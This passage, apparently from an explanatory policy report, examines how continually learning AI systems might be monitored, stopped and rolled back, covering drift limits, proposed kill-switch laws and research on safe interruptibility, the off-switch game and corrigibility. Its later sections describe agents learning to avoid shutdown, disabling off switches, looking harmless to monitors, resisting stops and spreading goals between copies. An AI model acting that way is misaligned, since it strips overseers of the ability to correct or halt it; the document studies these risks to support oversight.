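which is an enormous change. But if only one request in 500 is of this kind and CodeBot's other answers stay the same, the average drift is 0.90 ÷ 500 = 0.0018. A limit of 0.02 would not come close to catching it. At a million requests a day, CodeBot would be writing about 1,800 more pieces of unsafe code every day while remaining well within its limit. Now suppose instead that CodeBot learns to use a newer and perfectly good logging library, which changes 80% of its answers to 5% of requests. The drift is 0.04, twice the limit, and the company has to stop and re-evaluate.

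A different formula doesn't fix this. Developers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep a model close to its starting point during training, and it gives much more weight to behaviour that goes from very rare to common. If a model used to comply with one dangerous request in a million and now complies with half of them, the divergence on those requests is about 6.2, using natural logarithms. But if dangerous requests make up one request in 10,000, they add about 0.0006 to the average.

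Averaging across requests hides the change, so a better rule would set a separate limit for each sensitive kind of request. CodeBot would immediately exceed a limit on network code. But someone has to think of network code in advance and choose the right categories for sorting the answers. If the company had sorted them only by whether the code runs, the measured distance would have been zero, because 98% ran both before and after the update.

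The other candidate is a fixed set of test questions with a minimum score. It costs little to run and anyone can repeat it, but its scores vary more than one might expect. A model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests will usually score between 96% and 100% on 200 test questions, so a real loss of one percentage point would be hard to detect. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many questions.

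Frequent testing creates another problem for a model that learns from its conversations, because the tests are conversations too. The Initiative warns that the model may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. A company can keep test sessions out of the learning data, but the model might still come to recognise formal, systematic questioning and behave more cautiously under it than with customers. The Initiative places some hope in checking, after each batch of updates, whether the internal features that produce refusals are still there, but existing methods for finding such features assume that the model does not change.

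### What narrow limits cost

Critics object that limits tight enough to be safe would remove much of the reason for letting a system learn. Users want CodeBot to pick up a library that came out last month, or to stop repeating a mistake they have repeatedly corrected, and no one can list all such changes beforehand. The alarm software that learned to predict emergencies poses a problem for FDA's approach because its maker hadn't planned for the most valuable thing it learned. In the study that Eglovitch reports, Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change plans a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices. They think unidentified barriers keep makers from using the plans, so low use doesn't by itself show that the limits are too narrow.

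People who favour limits might reply that a plan can list what must not change, rather than everything a system may learn. CodeBot could then learn any library or house style, provided it kept refusing dangerous requests and writing secure connections. The maker of the alarm software can still apply for approval of the new ability, which falls outside its plan, though this takes time. FDA also notes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, so a maker can loosen the limits somewhat by testing more.

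Limiting learning in advance is a good answer to harms that somebody can name beforehand, and it suits a medical device with one job better than an assistant that people use for many different tasks. If nobody had put certificate checks on CodeBot's protected list, the company would again have to wait for a customer to notice the problem. FDA appears to accept that even a detailed plan can miss a risk. It suggests that makers consider how they will respond to risks they hadn't known about, and whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update.

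## The view that a shutdown capability should be required by law

Some legislators and campaigners want the law to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down, which would go further than a suggestion like FDA's. In most versions of the proposal, the government could also order a shutdown.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out much of the reasoning for this view in *Deployment corrections* (2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They start from the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model is exposed to real users, attackers and other software. Others arise because developers keep improving a model after release, which can take much less time than the months needed to build a new base model. This second concern is close to the one raised by continual learning, although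 the paper is about hosted models such as GPT-4, which changed from one release to the next.

### Preparing to stop a model

O'Brien and colleagues sort responses into five kinds, which are blocking users, throttling, forbidding certain high-stakes uses, disabling a capability, and shutdown. Disabling a capability could mean filtering out answers that look like malware, or withdrawing a version that a customer has trained further. Shutdown could mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, or destroying the model. If the developer can't tell whether going back to an earlier version would solve the problem, it may have to withdraw earlier versions too. It can also keep a list of approved customers who stay connected when it cuts off everyone else.

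The work has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the hourly limit on customer requests to its model. The old limit had kept stalling agents, which are programs that let the model pursue a goal by itself. The higher limit makes these agents practical, and thousands of people start using them. Journalists then discover that a political group is using agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing secrets about computer chips.

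The company responds well because it has prepared. It already has a plan for users who stretch the model's abilities in dangerous ways, and it has settled who makes the decision. Its security team picks up the story from the press and takes it to the head of security. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and it informs customers and government agencies. Recovery takes several months, while it identifies the people responsible and adds safeguards. Only then does it lift the limit. Nobody changed the model's weights at any point in this story. (The monitoring stage did less well than the rest, since reporters noticed the problem first.)

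O'Brien and colleagues doubt that companies will prepare thoroughly for shutdowns if left alone. A shutdown can break products that customers have built on a model, which hurts the developer's revenue and reputation and may send those customers to a competitor. If only the more careful companies are willing to pull a model, they risk falling behind the less careful ones. The paper therefore suggests encouraging good shutdown practice through outside measures such as regulation, industry standards or financial incentives. A law that binds all the large developers would remove some of the careful companies' disadvantage.

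### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives to require a shutdown capability. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shares the paper's vocabulary in its "graduated deployment-corrections framework". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, it was introduced days after OpenAI's agents, in an internal test of their hacking abilities, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

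Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the government's cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to write a rule. It would require each company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill requires the Secretary only to *consider* mandating milder measures, such as companies being able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or "an earlier version". Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes throttling as a requirement of the Act, but the bill leaves that to the Secretary.

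The mention of an earlier version concerns keeping customers' operations going while the main system is down. It does not require companies to be able to roll back, and nothing in the Act requires them to save checkpoints, keep them for a given time, or show that an old one still works.

The Act also doesn't mention learning after release. Suppose CodeBot's maker received an order to stop its outputs. The machines that answer programmers would stop, but the separate training machines could keep updating the model on feedback already collected. When the order ended, the company might switch on a version of CodeBot that nobody had ever used. The power to "shut down" the system might cover the training machines too, but the Act doesn't define the phrase. A company that receives an order must also preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators. In a system like ByteDance's recommender,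 though, the serving and training machines hold different weights, and a careful rule would require the company to save both.

### Which companies the Act would reach

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It covers only companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Act exempts purely academic, personal and non-commercial uses. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expected the revenue threshold to limit the law mostly to major developers and systems builders.

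These thresholds leave gaps. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased, according to Roll Call, so it had presumably earned nothing from customers. If "the technology" means a particular model, the Act would not cover that one, or any new model until the year after it had earned enough. The thresholds make more sense if the phrase covers everything a company builds on the same line of models. A continually learning system raises a similar question about computing power, because its training never quite finishes. The bill doesn't specify whether a year of training on users' feedback counts towards the $100 million. CISA could settle these points, since the Act requires it to update the definitions by rule every year.

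### Reports, orders and fines

Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow for a system that changes often. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, a model would go through 72 versions in that time.

If the Secretary decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, the Act would let the Secretary order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", tell users if possible, and confirm when it has finished. CISA would then check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. The Act sets no deadline in minutes or hours.

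A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for the first answer to a mistaken order.

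Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so either fine would exceed that income. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about 15% of its daily revenue to the larger fine, and might conceivably choose to pay it.

The bigger weakness is that the Act doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. CISA's checks come only after an order has been issued. If the switch then fails because of a technical defect, the company may avoid a fine by repairing it within 30 days of finding the fault. A rule written under the Act could add regular drills, which would make the requirement much stronger.

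### Where the proposals stand

The House bill is still a proposal, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a requirement of this kind, though the announcement doesn't give the question's wording.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a shutdown switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy thought another study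 would only cause delay.

AI bills had little momentum in Congress that week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites an Associated Press survey of Congress in which members of both parties expected none to move, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that, among other things, asked experts how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, this revived part of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had publicly opposed the bill. The journalist Fiona Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, quotes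 the complaint that its requirements were "technically infeasible".

The recommendations came out in November. The governor's office summarises them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as after release. The state could cap the use of AI to design its successors. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and reports of imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

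For a system that keeps learning, California's plan looks better than the House bill. Someone outside the company would verify the shutdown protocol before an emergency, and at Cursor's pace, officials would hear of a problem about ten versions later rather than 72. But the plan only recommends changes to the law, so the state can't enforce it yet.

In May 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly reports that several other MPs supported it, as did the head of the campaign group ControlAI, who argued that Britain can't be sovereign over AI without such a power. The amendment was a proposal from MPs rather than a government commitment. Its effect would depend on where a model runs. Turning off a British data centre would not stop a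 copy in Virginia, although the government might still block access to that copy from Britain.

### Who can actually make the stop

A law that lets an official order an AI system stopped has to direct that order to someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 article by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which a system can be stopped. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who control the relevant equipment or software and need not be the model's developer.

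An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. At the network level, a single internet address can be blocked, or the connections between many addresses can be cut. Closer to the user, a company can restrict access to the model or block a harness, the software through which a model uses tools and acts as an agent.

Suppose CodeBot's maker builds it on another company's model and rents machines from a cloud provider. The maker can cut off one programmer or all of them. The model's developer can cut off CodeBot's maker, or it can stop the model itself, which would perhaps also cut off thousands of other businesses. The cloud provider can disconnect the machines without knowing much about what runs on them. If CodeBot learns through an adapter that its maker trains, the maker is probably the only one that can pause the learning and leave the service running.

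The right measure depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who uses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator knowing. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop the criminal, but the escaped agent may require several broader stops at once, coordinated among those who control them. Whoever gives the order must work out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

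This fits poorly with the Act, under which orders go to the company offering the covered system and CISA checks that it has complied. That company controls the switch when the problem is a faulty model it hosts. But if an agent has moved to someone else's servers, the company could obey the order fully and the agent would keep running. California's report, as Newsweek describes it, envisions a multi-layered system instead of a single switch, which is closer to CSET's account.

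### The switch as a target

Some critics think mandatory switches would do more harm than the accidents they are meant to prevent. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the Act as policy inspired by science fiction. A serious argument against mandatory switches is that attackers could use them. A good kill switch works quickly, affects everyone and is hard to resist, which are exactly the properties an attacker would want. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, an attacker might disrupt them all by stealing a password, bribing an employee or convincingly forging a government order, without having to break into each one. Companies also use AI to defend their networks, so the shutdown could disable those defences just as the attack began. A law with fines of $20 million a day also encourages staff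 to obey a shutdown order before checking whether it is genuine.

In 2024, critics objected to building shutdown switches into computer chips. Researchers had proposed that AI chips include a small processor holding a licence, which a regulator would renew periodically or could revoke. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warned that such switches could attract hackers or let repressive governments halt projects they disliked. Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argued that related proposals would raise costs for American chipmakers and make customers fear that Washington could turn off their computers. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same thing.

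Supporters of the House bill have a good answer to much of this. According to DW, the Act would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order a private company to shut down its model. It doesn't require anything in the chips or give the government a way to shut models down itself. Any company that hosts a model can already stop serving it, so attackers could target that capability with or without the law. The Act does add a channel for government orders, and it doesn't specify how a company would confirm that an order is genuine. That seems fixable, for example by requiring two officials to confirm each order through separate channels, but the rules would have to include such a requirement.

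Misuse by the government is harder to deal with. The Act requires consultation, a report to Congress and a proportionate response, but the company must obey while it appeals. Kennedy's version avoids this by leaving the decision with the company, but O'Brien and colleagues expect the company to hesitate because it pays for the shutdown. Lieu's office prefers a clear legal process to improvisation, and points to the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users.

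### Damage to people who depend on the model

Even a justified shutdown can harm people. O'Brien and colleagues, who favour the capability, accept that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage. The danger grows as more services depend on a few models, and a business may not know which model its suppliers use. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and worried that an open-ended mandate would also cover search engines.

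The House bill's thresholds would exclude most makers of prescription software, but they wouldn't protect a small maker whose product stops working because the large model it runs on has been shut down. Supporters rely on the graduated response to address this problem, and the Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. O'Brien and colleagues propose that companies arrange fallbacks with their customers before an emergency and keep approved, safety-critical users connected.

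The approved list works well when the danger comes from other users, but badly when the fault is in the model's weights. In the scenario with the request limit, emergency services could safely keep the higher limit because they weren't running the destabilisation campaigns. But a hospital that stays connected to CodeBot after the bad update keeps receiving code without certificate checks, and a security failure there could do more harm than in most places. The hospital needs a different system to fall back on, which can be an earlier version of CodeBot only if that version predates the fault.

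### Rivals and open weights

The last major objection is that the law would restrain only the companies that are easiest to reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The Act covers a large company that offers such a model as a hosted service, but an order to that company cannot recall downloaded copies. An article on Lieu's website describes American officials debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as these quickly catch up with those of the leading American developers. Some customers may choose a model that nobody can switch off if they think an American one might suddenly be shut down.

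By contrast, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to release products sooner and win customers in higher-stakes work. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the announcement from Lieu's office. That is plausible for a bank that wants assurance about an agent with access to its accounts, but less so for a start-up that mostly wants service without interruptions. Beall offers no evidence on how many customers are of each kind.

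Supporters can also say that a partial rule is worth having if the most capable systems are hosted ones. That is a reasonable argument for the Act, but open models can affect hosted ones. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of one company's model leak, and users use it to develop attacks that get past the filters on a stronger hosted model. The hosted model's owner temporarily withdraws it, but the leaked model stays in use because its developer cannot recall it. If downloaded copies also learned from their users, they would soon differ, and a developer who wanted to correct them would have no single version to correct.

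## The view that stopping and reverting cannot be relied on

Some AI safety researchers worry that a system that keeps learning may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, or to interfere with the shutdown. A law that requires a company to keep a shutdown switch therefore can't ensure that the switch will work as well a year later as it did when it was tested. The case rests mostly on theory and on tests of frozen models, because there are hardly any continually learning language models to test.

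### What an agent learns from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns the robot a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from this will stay indoors and sort, although its owner still needs the boxes outside brought in.

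The robot can end up this way without any instinct for self-preservation, because outings bring little reward when people keep cutting them short. For the same reason, a robot that found a way to disable its stop button would get more reward by using it, since an uninterrupted outing is worth 1.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in the long run. As the agent keeps learning, the rewards it would earn if interruptions stopped for good must approach the best possible for the original task. This must hold however the operator chooses when to interrupt and whatever the agent does during an interruption. An agent that meets the definition learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

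Orseau and Armstrong's solution depends partly on how the operator interrupts the robot. If someone picks the robot up, its records show that carrying boxes sometimes ends in no reward, which looks like a fact about the world. In their solution, the operator instead takes over the robot's controls and walks it inside, so the records show the robot taking a different action. What the robot learns from those records depends on its algorithm.

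Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for this kind of learning. Both keep an estimate of the reward that will follow from each action in each situation, and after every step they revise the estimate for the action just taken:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × value of next action)

Here *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The algorithms differ only in the last term, where Q-learning uses the best next action available and Sarsa uses the one the robot actually took. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and being sent back by the operator is worth 0. If the operator sends the robot back every other time, then ignoring *γ*, Q-learning still values going outside at 1, while Sarsa averages over what happened and values it at 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the robot keeps going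 outside under Q-learning but stays inside under Sarsa.

Sarsa needs only a small fix. When the operator has imposed an action, the modified version replaces it in the calculation with one the robot would have chosen under its own rules.

The guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it could not do if an operator always interrupted it in the same place. The proofs therefore assume that the robot occasionally ignores the button, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, which is an awkward condition for a safety switch. One schedule that satisfies the proofs sets the chance of ignoring a press at 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. That is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A designer can lower these probabilities, but not to zero.

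Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that cannot be built, one that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer this result as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

### From warehouse robots to language models

Unlike both algorithms, Cursor's training on live use adjusts the weights directly towards outputs that scored well. This makes it a form of policy search, and Orseau and Armstrong thought it unclear whether such methods could easily be made safe in their sense.

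*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives some reason for concern. It shows that an algorithm that simply maximises the reward it collects has two incentives to get around a supervisor. It can steer towards situations where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch beforehand. It can also adapt its behaviour to avoid triggering the supervisor's check, for example by looking harmless on inspection. Ordinary Sarsa has only the first incentive, and Q-learning has neither. One version of Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it learns about the behaviour it is currently following. Other researchers had thought that this kind of learning explained the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning. However, an agent that ignores interruptions also fails to learn to avoid damaging itself.

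Suppose CodeBot can change settings on customers' servers, engineers can halt any session, and the company scores a halted session at zero. Training will then favour whatever leads to fewer halts. CodeBot might stop making risky changes, which is the intended result. It might instead break a risky change into small pieces that no engineer thinks worth halting, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

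Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving halted sessions out of the training data, a seemingly easy fix, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded Composer's invalid tool calls. A CodeBot trained without its halted sessions could likewise gradually learn to provoke a halt whenever a task was going badly, because it would not be penalised for a halted session.

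None of this proves that a language model trained on its own live behaviour will learn to avoid interruptions. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a limited number of situations, all of which the agent can revisit indefinitely, and a reward that correctly measures what people want. Coding for the public meets none of these conditions, so the reassuring results don't apply to it either. Whether a model learns to avoid interruptions also depends on how often they happen. Engineers might halt hundreds of CodeBot sessions a day, which is enough for the model to learn a pattern, but they might shut down the whole product once or never.

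### The off-switch game

Unlike the warehouse robot, which learns from past interruptions, an agent that plans ahead might take account of a stop it has never experienced. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone.

Their robot exists to serve one person but isn't certain what she wants. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or it can switch itself off. Let *U* be the true value of the action to her, with switching off worth 0. The robot's gain from waiting is

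*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs and *π*(*U*) is the probability that she lets an action of value *U* go ahead. If she always judges correctly, *Δ* is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision to stop it is then useful information, since it means the action would have done harm.

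Suppose CodeBot worked this way and had a server change ready. The change is worth 10 if it helps and −10 if it does harm, and *p* is CodeBot's estimate of the chance that it helps. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average. Waiting for an engineer who is always right is worth 10*p*, because she blocks every harmful change. If she is right only nine times in ten, she blocks a tenth of the good changes and lets through a tenth of the harmful ones, so waiting is worth 9*p* − (1 − *p*).

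| Estimated chance that the change helps | Act at once | Wait for an engineer who is always right | Wait for an engineer who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With the perfect engineer, the gain from waiting falls from 4 to 0.1 as CodeBot becomes more certain, but it never becomes a loss. The fallible engineer is right 90% of the time, so waiting becomes a loss once CodeBot's confidence passes 90%. An agent that maximises expected value then bypasses the switch to help her.

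A system is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler shut it down. If CodeBot's confidence were well founded, it would be right more often than the engineer. The danger is unfounded confidence. On the bad Monday, thousands of programmers accepted code without a certificate check, and CodeBot would have treated each acceptance as evidence that they wanted the check left out.

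Continual learning weakens the incentive in another way. In the game, the robot can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. A system that learns from every user has many other sources. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Garber and colleagues' later extension of the game, in which private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. An assistant trained on millions of conversations would have much information that its supervisor lacks.

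A designer could try to keep the agent unsure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people make mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat unsure. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very unsure robot will defer too often to be useful. Customers pay for a learning system largely because it stops asking about things they have already told it.

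*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the game assumes an agent already trying to serve human preferences, and that building one is a hard unsolved problem. Some researchers would therefore make accepting a stop part of the agent's goals, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's doubt. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to convert any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate terms to the agent's objective, including a penalty for actions that permanently remove future options. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. Such an agent could grow more certain about everything else without gaining a reason to resist being stopped.

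*The Veto Variable* also describes a more hopeful view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may make deference stable, so that small departures from it tend to correct themselves. If so, further learning needn't weaken deference, provided the later training keeps rewarding it. CodeBot's later training rewards code that programmers accept, which does little to encourage or discourage deference.

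### How a model's values might change after release

Today's language models don't obviously calculate expected values as the robot in the game does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways that learning could change such models' goals. It is the third post in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong.

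One problem is that the developer loses control over what the training teaches. Before release, the developer can choose tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the system learns from the work it does. Among humans, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The post compares this with an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, a task that could easily reward concealment.

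Reflection can also change a model's values. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and may settle them by ranking one above the others. Subramani and colleagues call the broader process value systematisation, in which a simple general value absorbs many particular ones, as when someone starts from everyday morality and becomes a utilitarian. An ordinary chatbot loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends, but a continual learner can save it. If CodeBot concluded that a customer's unfinished work comes before everything else, it might respond differently the next time an engineer asked it to stop.

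Values could also spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared weight updates. A copy that acquired a goal of gaining long-term influence would have a reason to pass it on, so such goals might spread more readily than harmless ones. The three routes could work together. For example, a bad habit picked up on the job could turn into a settled goal through reflection and then spread to other copies.

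*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that a model's concepts may shift even if nothing else about it changes. A model that learns to classify a request differently may no longer refuse it, even though nobody trained the refusal away. A model could presumably also come to classify an instruction to stop differently, and no longer follow it.

Subramani and colleagues also argue that developers will lose the "last-mover advantage". At present, safety training and testing come after nearly everything else that shapes a model, but if the model learns in use, its users and tasks keep shaping it afterwards. It may learn dangerous information that the developer kept out of its training. Testers can invent a memory store as large as a real one, but they will struggle to imitate months of connected experience. Monitoring may also become less effective, because an agent that can see and learn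 from the scores a monitor gives its outputs is in effect training to get past the monitor. This could delay a shutdown, since people often order one in response to a monitor's alarm.

Subramani and colleagues think the danger is much greater if updates can take a model arbitrarily far from its tested state and nobody can read what it has learned. For that reason they consider it somewhat unlikely that companies will release such agents to the public, though competition from open-source models might push them to. Unless that competition or regulators push against it, they find it plausible that companies will keep these agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots, but they are unsure how likely this is. Learning that stays in readable text would reduce most of the risks and give monitors something extra to inspect. Developers could also correct a model's mistakes soon after they appeared.

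One of their suggestions is to withhold each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on. This would keep bad outputs out of the weights, but it might bring back Composer's problem, since training would never penalize the model for a rejected output.

### Cutting the power

Many engineers would reply that a model's goals don't matter if shutting it down doesn't depend on them. To shut CodeBot down, its maker ends the program on the serving machines or cuts off access to it, and nothing in the weights can affect whether that works. A rollback doesn't depend on the model's goals either. It replaces the weights and removes anything CodeBot had learned about avoiding interruptions, although CodeBot could learn it again from the same data.

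The reply makes a useful distinction between stopping a model and asking it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested how seven current models responded to requests to stop. The average rate of failure to comply ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the kind of work, and the worst result for a single model was 11.7%. None of the models was learning during the tests, so the results don't show whether learning would improve or worsen compliance. Even so, these failure rates are high enough that a company shouldn't rely on requests alone. If it asked 10,000 agents to stop and 2% failed to, 200 would still be running.

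A shutdown control outside the system can keep it from refusing to stop, but does much less to keep it from avoiding situations where people would stop it. In the warehouse, the shutdown worked every time, but the robot still learned to stay where nobody would shut it down. If training has taught a model to look harmless to its monitor, operators may see no reason to press the power switch, even if it works.

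The reply also depends on the model being unable to reach the machinery that stops it. This is less certain for agents with hacking skills, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and for any agent that works on its own developer's systems. If CodeBot's maker used CodeBot to maintain its release software, CodeBot would be writing some of the code used to stop it.

Readable memory, which Subramani and colleagues generally favour, has a weakness here. If everything an agent has learned is in text files, it can start new agents with copies of those files, without stealing any weights. Deleting the original's memory would leave the copies in place. The company hosting the underlying model could still cut off the new agents if it could tell which accounts were running them.

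Finally, a sudden stop can do damage that a cooperative agent would avoid. If engineers cut CodeBot off halfway through moving a customer's database, they may leave the data split between two machines. Orseau and Armstrong describe a related, unsolved problem in which an agent knows it will be interrupted at two every morning and should leave its work in good order beforehand. Their method teaches an agent to act as if no interruption were coming, so this problem may need a completely different method. Meanwhile, a company can ask the agent to finish safely and cut the power if it is still running a minute later.

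## Whether an earlier checkpoint restores the earlier system

A company that has stopped a faulty system usually wants to put an earlier version back into service. Loading the earlier weights restores only part of that version, because its answers also depended on the instructions, tools, filters and memory around the model. If the system keeps learning, the company must also decide where the learning resumes. AI Engineer distinguishes a serving rollback, which changes the checkpoint used to answer users, from learning recovery, which settles the data and training state used to produce the next checkpoint.

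### What has to be saved together

Suppose CodeBot's maker goes back to Sunday's checkpoint after Monday's bad update. The table lists the parts that need a matching copy and what can go wrong without one.

| Part | What can go wrong without a matching copy |
|---|---|
| Weights | CodeBot goes on leaving out the certificate check |
| Optimizer state (running averages of past updates, which shape the next one) | The next updates differ from those Sunday's system would have made |
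| Per-user add-ons | Adapters trained on Wednesday's weights run on Sunday's, and personalised answers get worse |
| Persistent memory | CodeBot reads a note saying "this project skips certificate checks" and follows it |
| Prompts and tools | CodeBot gets instructions meant for a later version, or calls a tool whose format has changed |
| Filters | A filter tuned to Wednesday's mistakes misses Sunday's |
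| Record of data already used | The training machines repeat some feedback and skip some |

If the company restored Sunday's data record exactly, CodeBot would move on to Monday's feedback and learn the same fault again. The company needs the record to find the bad stretch of data and leave it out.

Some faults lie outside the weights. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A caching bug made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Later, a new instruction to keep answers short lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked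 like one vague decline. The models' weights had not changed, so restoring older ones would not have fixed these faults.

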